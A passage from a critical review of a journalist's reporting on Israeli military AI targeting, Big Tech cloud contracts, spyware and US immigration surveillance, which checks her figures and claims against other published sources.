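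She has since found stronger testimony in *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor whose title is the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage. In *“NAZA” and Israel’s History of Automated Warfare*, her October 2026 article for The Nation, she quotes officers who told Abraham that coordinating air strikes was "fun" or "like a video game". She contrasts them with 27 air force pilots who refused to take part in operations they called "illegal and immoral" after a one-ton bomb dropped on a Gaza City apartment block in 2002 killed a Hamas founder and 14 other people. She argues that automation has since made such killings routine for secular, liberal Israelis.

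But a lot besides the software changed between 2002 and 2023. The officers in the film were working in the weeks after 7 October, and Israeli politics had by then moved in the direction she describes in *Killing at Scale*. The pilots who objected also killed from a distance, so the distancing effect cannot be as simple as a screen replacing a view of the victim.

An experiment by Yahli Shereshevsky, a law lecturer at the University of Haifa, with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross found no evidence of the automation bias that many critics assume, a tendency to defer to a machine's recommendation. Shereshevsky (2026) reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision support system. The gap was widest when many civilians might die,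 and it disappeared when participants got more detailed information.

This counts against the idea that people simply trust machines, though Shereshevsky stresses that it is a single study with clear limits. The participants could distrust a recommendation because of its source only if they knew the source. In the Gaza war, senior Israeli commanders often did not know it because, the Post found, the reports they received did not distinguish algorithmic from human findings. A soldier told by his superiors to accept the list is also in a different position from a volunteer answering questions. Goodfriend's claim about moral judgment may still be right, but to test it she would need to compare people doing the same job with and without the software, under similar orders.

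The loss of ordinary skills is easier to document. According to the Post, Unit 8200 cut Arabic specialists as it reorganised around data, and by 7 October 60 percent of its staff worked in engineering and technology, twice the share of a decade earlier. Two former commanders partly blamed the focus on AI for the failure to foresee the attack. An experienced analyst had found Hamas's plans for breaching the border but could not get a meeting with the unit's top commanders in time. She still had the necessary skills, so her case is an example of commanders who had stopped listening to analysts rather than of lost skills.

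### Mistranslation and unfamiliar terrain

On the Boston Review panel published as *Artificial Reason*, Goodfriend said that people should name the specific tool they mean, because each one fails in a different way.

Goodfriend said the Israeli army's automatic translation of intercepted Palestinian communications is known to "mistranslate words constantly". She did not cite a source, but there is some support for the claim. Former senior officers told the Post that an internal audit found Arabic-language systems failing on key slang words and phrases, and two people said an audit had rated one language tool as less accurate than a human officer. Another person said a system could not tell whether "batikh", Arabic for watermelon, meant the fruit or a bomb, for which Hamas members used it as code. These accounts establish that the tools made serious mistakes, but none gave an error rate that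 would show how often.

Her other example was the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform made by the American company Palantir. She said its anomaly detection, which looks for unusual features in satellite images, has a very high error rate on terrain unlike that in its training images. This is plausible, because software trained on desert images may flag an ordinary mountain road as unusual. But she offered no test or figure, and the size of the problem in Iran would depend on which images Palantir had trained it on and who checked the results.

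Kevin Baker, a historian of computing on the same panel, thought that arguing about accuracy was a mistake because it "lets the technology itself guide the conversation". He said these systems often hit exactly what their users ask them to hit, and that choosing targets is a political matter. He complained that early in the Iran war, people discussed whether Anthropic's Claude model had bombed a site instead of whether the war was legal or moral. Goodfriend had been making a similar point since April 2024, so his objection applies to only part of her work, including her examples on the panel. Her case against the bombing depends very little on the flaws in the translation software.

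### One strike every 77 seconds

She also gave the panel two figures for the speed of automated war. She said that Israel struck once every two minutes at the height of the bombing of Gaza, and that two years later Israel and the United States struck Iran once every 77 seconds. Those rates equal 720 strikes a day in Gaza and about 1,120 in Iran. She gave no source for either figure.

The Gaza figure probably comes from the first two days of the war, when the air force hit 1,500 targets, or one every 1.9 minutes. Other published counts give different rates. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites the army's count of 15,000 targets in 35 days. Brianna Rosen, a former US National Security Council official, told Responsible Statecraft that Israel had attacked roughly 25,000 in two months. In her New York Review essay, Goodfriend uses a peak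 rate from the Israeli historian Adam Raz that is four times the rate she gave the panel.

| Period | Source | Targets or strikes a day | One every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, first 48 hours | *Killing at Scale* | 750 | 1.9 minutes |
| Gaza, first 35 days | Ben Daniel | about 430 | 3.4 minutes |
| Gaza, first two months | Responsible Statecraft | about 410 | 3.5 minutes |
| Gaza, peak | Boston Review | 720 | 2 minutes |
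| Gaza, peak, by Raz's estimate | Your Democracy | 2,880 | 30 seconds |
| Iran | Boston Review | about 1,120 | 77 seconds |

At Raz's rate the army would have hit its first 15,000 targets in just over five days, so his figure can only describe short bursts. A slip between "every two minutes" and "two a minute" is possible but unlikely, because Raz told the Post that he had calculated the rate himself. Alnajar, citing King, attributes 428 targets a day to Lavender, but that figure is 15,000 targets divided by 35 days, so it almost certainly covers everything the army attacked, whatever the source of the target.

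If Goodfriend's peak figure for Gaza comes from the first 48 hours, it is poor evidence of what AI did. The air force was then working through a target bank that the army had built up over years, and it turned to the Gospel to refill the bank when it ran low, according to the Post. Algorithms may have supplied some of the stored targets too, since the army had used the new systems in its 2021 war in Gaza. But the bombing was fastest before the refilling began, and afterwards it averaged a little over 400 targets a day for weeks. On these numbers, AI mattered mainly because it kept the army from running out of targets. In the first 35 days of this war, Israel attacked more than twice as many targets as in all 51 days of the 2014 war.

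The comparison with Iran is weaker still. A strike rate depends not only on the supply of targets but also on the number of aircraft and munitions, the distance they must fly, the enemy's air defences and what commanders allow. Two air forces were bombing Iran. If they split the strikes equally, each carried out about 560 a day, fewer than Israel alone at the peak Goodfriend gives for Gaza. The definition of a strike may also vary between counts, because one target can take several bombs. Jacobin's *Artificial Intelligence Is Already Making War More Horrific* (2026) reports that Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said AI helped his forces "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds". His statement supports Goodfriend's view that the software speeds up decisions, but it does not show by how much.

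A better measure would be how many targets the same analysts could find and properly check with and without the software. The closest available figures come from Aviv Kochavi, the former chief of staff, who boasted that analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that the Gospel produced 100 a day. His figures don't show how many of the targets were valid.

Shereshevsky thinks the supply of targets is a deeper danger than automation bias. The laws of war allow an army to attack enemy fighters but do not require it to attack all of them, and armies have often held back partly because they could not find more. Software removes that limit, so an army can cause far more destruction even if every strike is lawful. He and Yuval Shany have considered stricter rules for such strikes, including a presumption that they are illegal when civilian harm passes a fixed threshold. A reservist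 made a similar point about the number of targets to Goodfriend in July 2025, saying the bombing would do enormous damage "even if the intelligence and the air force did everything professionally".

As Shereshevsky says, it is an open question whether Israel would have destroyed less of Gaza without these systems. Ben Daniel is sure it would have destroyed less, because the software supplied both the targets and the appearance of legality. Netanyahu's outburst suggests he would have ordered the bombing anyway. But Halevi's reply suggests the army still wanted approved targets, and without the software it would have had to find them more slowly or drop the requirement.

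## Technology companies and surveillance in the United States: her reporting since 2024

Goodfriend had covered Israeli security industry events since 2019. Founders and generals there used to go out of their way to say that algorithms made war more precise and so more humane. At the first DefenseTech Summit, which opened at Tel Aviv University on 10 December 2024, speakers no longer seemed to feel the need. She described the summit in *With Gaza war and Trump’s return, Silicon Valley embraces a military renaissance*, which +972 Magazine published on 31 December. Noam Perski of Palantir, which sells software to the US and Israeli militaries, said former tech bros were now "defense tech bros". Hamutal Meridor, who once ran Palantir's Israeli business, remembered protests outside the office and said everyone now seemed to find the work "cool again".

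Goodfriend argued that the Gaza war had failed to achieve Israel's aims but had benefited American executives and investors. That month an American investment firm had bought Paragon, an Israeli spyware company, for over half a billion dollars. The head of Palantir Israel had told Forbes Israel that demand "skyrocketed" after 7 October. Speakers at a defence conference have reasons to sound optimistic, but the change in mood extended well beyond Tel Aviv. In June 2025, as KQED reported, four current and former executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir joined a new US Army technology advisory unit as lieutenant colonels.

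### What Google, Microsoft and Amazon supplied

In *Militarised AI*, a London Review of Books post of 28 January 2025, Goodfriend discussed leaked documents made public the week before. According to her summary, Google gave the Israeli army access to Vertex, which applies AI algorithms to datasets, and to its AI assistant Gemini. The army's use of OpenAI's GPT-4, which it accessed through Microsoft's Azure cloud, rose twenty-fold. Amazon expanded storage for data that informed operations in Gaza, and soldiers joked that retrieving classified information from its servers was like "making an order from Amazon".

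These facts come from other people's reporting, and some are better supported than others. A twenty-fold rise does not show how much the army used GPT-4 or for what, though the Associated Press later found that the army used OpenAI models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications. *The Destruction in Gaza*, Yildirim's October 2025 article for Gizmodo, cites a Washington Post report that the Israeli military was still requesting access to Gemini in November 2024. Goodfriend states that Google gave access, which a request alone does not establish.

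She also describes how the requests reached the companies. Israel mobilised 360,000 reservists after the Hamas attack, including some who held senior jobs at Google, Microsoft or Amazon in Tel Aviv. The bombing and ground invasion were producing more data than the army could store or process, so these reservists asked their employers for help. Goodfriend does not say how many did. Soldiers and company staff already had close ties. Microsoft had earned millions from hosting development meetings and workshops for intelligence units, and according to +972, soldiers spoke of Azure employees as if they belonged to the unit.

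Goodfriend thinks the companies gained data as well as fees. She writes that in exchange for technology and expertise, the army offered them "an unlimited supply of data" to refine their products, but she cites no contract or document for this exchange. A cloud company that stores intercepted phone calls is holding a customer's files, and the contract terms determine whether it may train its own products on them. Her 2023 argument that soldiers with cameras were working for industry lacked the same evidence. The companies may still have learned a lot from running large systems for a demanding customer in wartime. The fees are easier to establish, since Google and Amazon's joint contract with Israel, Project Nimbus, is worth $1.2 billion.

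Google Cloud's Anna Kowalczyk told reporters in April 2024 that its work was "not directed at highly sensitive, classified or military workloads" involving weapons or intelligence. This describes what the work was for, but soldiers could have used the same services for something else. Google, Amazon and OpenAI did not answer Yildirim's questions in October 2025.

In August 2025 The Guardian reported that Israel was storing Palestinians' mobile phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud platform. Microsoft reviewed the claims, found evidence for some of them, and in September cut off some of its services to an Israeli military unit. The company denies having known about the surveillance beforehand, although The Guardian reported that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had discussed hosting intelligence material with the head of Unit 8200 in late 2021. Hossam Nasr, a former Microsoft worker who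 organises against the contracts, told Yildirim that the vast majority of the company's business with the army remained intact. Microsoft's findings do not establish that it used Palestinians' calls to improve its products.

### Monitoring what immigrants say

Goodfriend turned to American policing in *The AI Dragnet*, an article Dissent published in partnership with The Intercept in April 2025. She starts with Rita Murad, a Palestinian citizen of Israel and a student at the Technion, an Israeli university. Police arrested Murad in November 2023 over three Instagram stories posted on the morning of the Hamas attack, and she faced up to five years in prison. Goodfriend thought something similar might soon happen in the United States.

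In March 2025 Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, announced "Catch and Revoke", an initiative to use AI to cancel foreign students' visas faster. Algorithms would collect material from social media, news outlets and doxing sites, which publish people's personal details. Immigration agents detained students and graduates who had protested against the Gaza war, among them Mahmoud Khalil of Columbia and Rümeysa Öztürk of Tufts. Goodfriend also cites reports that Palantir was building ImmigrationOS, a database that could track immigrants' locations in real time, for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, Palantir received the $30 million award for the system on 18 April 2025. Todd Lyons, then ICE's acting director, told a trade fair that month that deportation should work "like [Amazon] Prime, but with human beings".

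Murad's case is less like Khalil's and Öztürk's than the opening of the article suggests, because Murad is a citizen who faced a criminal charge for what she posted, while Khalil and Öztürk are noncitizens whom the government was trying to deport. Goodfriend also does not show that an algorithm picked out any of the people she names. She concedes that in some cases the State Department used informants, blacklists and "technology as simple as a screenshot".

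In an interview with Goodfriend, Ben Wizner, a privacy lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, gave a better reason to worry about AI, which is that some surveillance used to cost too much to be worth doing. A government with thousands of hours of recorded conversation once needed people to listen to it all. Now it can run a language model over the recordings and decide whom to exclude. This would be cheap even if the model were inaccurate. Goodfriend argues that where AI "falters technically, it delivers ideologically", because officials can use its results to justify what they already wanted to do.

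She discussed the subject again in May 2025 on a podcast from The Intercept (2025), with Chris Gelardi, a reporter who covers surveillance in New York. ICE has since expanded its monitoring much as she feared. According to Tech4Humanity Lab's *An Overview of the U.S. Immigration Surveillance Infrastructure*, the agency is hiring analysts to scan Facebook, X, TikTok and Instagram and launching a programme to monitor social media 24 hours a day.

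### Spyware for ICE

In August 2025 Goodfriend visited the Tel Aviv headquarters of the spyware company Paragon. Paragon makes Graphite, which breaks into a phone without the owner clicking on anything. The operator can then read encrypted messages and turn on the camera and microphone. Her article "The Strongman's Surveillance State", published in Boston Review that September, is about the Trump administration's decision to revive a $2 million contract between Paragon and ICE. Her source for the deal was a federal procurement form that the journalist Jack Poulson had circulated.

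Goodfriend dates ICE's original spyware deal to 2023, but ICE signed it in September 2024, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Immigration Agency Contract with Spyware Company Poses Risk to Rights* (2024). She may have confused it with President Biden's 2023 executive order restricting commercial spyware. The government suspended the contract in October 2024, a week after news of it broke, to check that it complied with the order, according to the digital rights group Access Now. Her account of the politics is correct, since Biden's officials stopped the work and Trump's restarted it. But ICE wanted the software while Biden was still president, and the FBI had tested Pegasus, a rival Israeli product from NSO Group, in 2020 and 2021.

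To describe the effect on victims, Goodfriend used her fieldwork interview with Salah Hamouri, a Palestinian lawyer with French citizenship who was one of six activists to find Pegasus on their phones in late 2021. After going to the gym, he saw that his Instagram account had apparently been active while his phone was in a locker. A forensic scan confirmed the hack, and he spent months offline. When he met Goodfriend in Ramallah in 2022, he was carrying a flip phone. "Nowhere was free from their control," he told her. His experience is good evidence of what such spyware does to a person, though he was describing Pegasus, not Paragon's Graphite. In 2025 WhatsApp found more than 90 users who had been targeted with Graphite, and researchers confirmed infections on the phones of journalists and activists in Italy.

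Michigan Public's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026), an NPR report, dates the end of the contract to 20 January 2026, when ICE closed it out. In a letter to Congress on 1 April, Lyons said he had approved spyware for Homeland Security Investigations, the ICE branch that pursues traffickers and foreign terrorist groups. He did not name the product. He said the agency complied with Biden's order and that any use would meet constitutional requirements. Access Now says ICE told Congress it had used Paragon's tools in drug cases, but by NPR's account the letter does not include that statement.

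The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, told NPR it had not "entered another contract with Paragon Solutions, Inc." ICE may still be using Paragon's software, however, because Paragon's American owner has merged it with another company, REDLattice. NPR found no ICE contract with REDLattice, but ICE could be buying the software through a reseller. Just Futures Law, an advocacy group that sued ICE for its records in October 2025, still could not tell in May 2026 whether the agency had stopped using Paragon, moved it to another contract or switched to a different supplier.

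### Palantir and Dataminr near Gaza

After the ceasefire of October 2025, about 200 American military personnel began working at the Civil-Military Coordination Center, a warehouse in southern Israel, to carry out President Trump's plan for Gaza. Goodfriend reported in +972 on 28 November that two American surveillance companies, Palantir and Dataminr, had a role there. Responsible Statecraft also published the article, under the title *US firms will help Israel spy on and target Gazans*. A seating chart listed a "Maven Field Service Representative", Maven being Palantir's targeting platform. Presentations at the centre had mentioned Dataminr, which monitors social media for governments and companies. Neither company replied to her.

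The chart and the presentations are good evidence that the companies were involved, but much weaker evidence of what they were doing. Goodfriend infers their role from what the products can do and from Israeli proposals for Gaza. Under those proposals, Palestinians would move into fenced compounds of about 25,000 people, and the Shin Bet would check each person for ties to Hamas before letting them in. Software that maps personal connections would suit that task. It would probably also flag a great many people, because Hamas had governed Gaza since 2007 and hundreds of thousands had some tie to it through public sector work.

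Later reporting confirmed Palantir's presence at the centre but described a more mundane job. *Palantir's AI Is Already Playing a Major Role in Tracking Gaza Aid*, published by Drop Site News in February 2026, cites three diplomatic sources who said the company had a permanent desk there and provided the technology for tracking aid deliveries. A photograph published with the article shows Palantir's mapping software on a screen at the centre. Goodfriend's article does not establish that Palantir had agreed to help with screening, though a company that tracks aid could also do that.

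She also says Palantir won a $10 billion contract to refine Maven. Yildirim describes a broader $10 billion contract with the US Army for software and data.

In the mid-2010s, Dataminr gave the FBI access to everything on Twitter. Police departments later used it to follow Black Lives Matter protests, and in March 2025 Los Angeles police used it to monitor people calling for a ceasefire in Gaza. Its name appeared in American presentations about Gaza only after that, so its history runs in the opposite direction from the one Goodfriend would soon describe.

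### Whether ICE's methods came from Israel

Goodfriend's boldest claim about the United States is that ICE is "following in Israel's footsteps" and has adapted tactics from Gaza. She made it in *ICE operations increasingly resemble Israeli occupation. That’s no coincidence*, published in +972 Magazine on 12 February 2026. Federal agents were then carrying out mass immigration raids in Minnesota with facial recognition and other AI tools, which Hendrix (2026) also describes in *AI, Surveillance and the Siege of Minneapolis*. Less than two weeks later, Goodfriend discussed her article with the journalist Peter Beinart on a podcast from the Foundation for Middle East Peace (FMEP, 2026).

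Much of Goodfriend's argument rests on similarities between American and Israeli surveillance tools. When an ICE agent photographs someone's face with Mobile Fortify, the app checks it against biometric databases, much as Blue Wolf does in Hebron. But NEC, a Japanese company, makes Mobile Fortify, and Goodfriend offers no evidence that NEC or ICE based it on the Israeli app.

She also compares ELITE, which Palantir built for DHS, with Pillar of Fire, an Israeli mapping system. Both put targets on a mobile map. A veteran of Unit 8200 told her that his unit would upload targets to the Israeli system and share them with troops in the field. ELITE also opens a dossier on each person, with a "confidence score" that estimates whether ICE has the person's current address. This differs from the security ratings Israel assigns to Palestinians, which estimate how dangerous a person is. Goodfriend says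 Blue Wolf rates people from one to ten, although former soldiers described three colours. She may have merged it with the separate "lone wolf" algorithm in her later New York Review essay.

The commercial links are real, but they prove less than she suggests. DHS has bought from Paragon and Cellebrite, both companies with roots in Israeli intelligence. Cellebrite sells tools for getting into phones, and ICE announced in June 2019 that it intended to buy from the company. These purchases show that Israeli products reached American immigration enforcement, but not that ICE learned from Israel how to run a raid.

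Palantir is the weakest example for her argument because its work for American homeland security came before its Tel Aviv office. It opened that office in 2015, and a DHS spokesperson told Yildirim in October 2025 that the department had contracted with Palantir for fourteen years, or since about 2011. Goodfriend also writes that DHS began experimenting with data mining only in Trump's first term, but in Dissent she writes that ICE signed contracts in 2015 with Palantir and another company, Babel, both of which mined personal data from thousands of sources.

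Palantir could still have improved its American products with what it learned in Israel. Juan Sebastián Pinto, a former employee who now campaigns for AI regulation, told Goodfriend that DHS platforms bring "war-grade technologies we see in Gaza to American neighborhoods". His comparison is informed, but he does not trace any feature of ELITE to Gaza, and Palantir could also have drawn on its work for the American military. Design documents or the work histories of ELITE's engineers might show where its features came from.

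She has better evidence of training. American police have travelled to Israel for decades, and she quotes officers who went. Bill Ayub, a sheriff from southern California, saw predictive policing tools there in 2017 and recalled thinking, "We'd be in jail if we did something like that here." Craig Bonner, the Santa Barbara police chief, said in 2022 that American law or the constitution would often forbid what he had seen. The participants she quotes all belonged to local forces, not ICE. She says immigration officials also took part in exchanges, but she doesn't name any ICE official who brought a particular technique home. Trump appointees did attend a 2018 security forum in Jerusalem where an Israeli minister boasted of using algorithms to find potential terrorists.

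The American system also has a long domestic history. *American Dragnet* (2022) described how ICE used data for deportation before Trump returned to office. Lawfare traces the constant monitoring of immigrants, including social media scraping and algorithmic analysis, to a federal vetting framework of February 2018. Reason's *ICE Is Bringing Military Occupation and Recruitment Tactics to America* (2026) attributes the agency's methods to America's own wars abroad, and Freedom House describes the monitoring of noncitizens as part of a global trend.

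Goodfriend's earlier work is consistent with these explanations. In *The AI Dragnet* she called Israel only one of several testing grounds and said the harshest effects had been at American and European borders, including at migrant detention centres in Texas and Greece. She returned to borders in "The New Old Warfare", which Boston Review identifies as her review of *The Walls Have Eyes*, Petra Molnar's book on migration and AI. A tool could spread from a border to the interior of a country without having been used in Gaza.

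DHS told NPR in a statement that its methods respect civil liberties and the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. Goodfriend says Trump removed whatever limits existed on using such tools indiscriminately. Ayub and Bonner had seen the Israeli methods years earlier and said American law was an obstacle to using them. If Goodfriend is right, the removal of those limits explains more about what ICE does now than the trips to Israel do.
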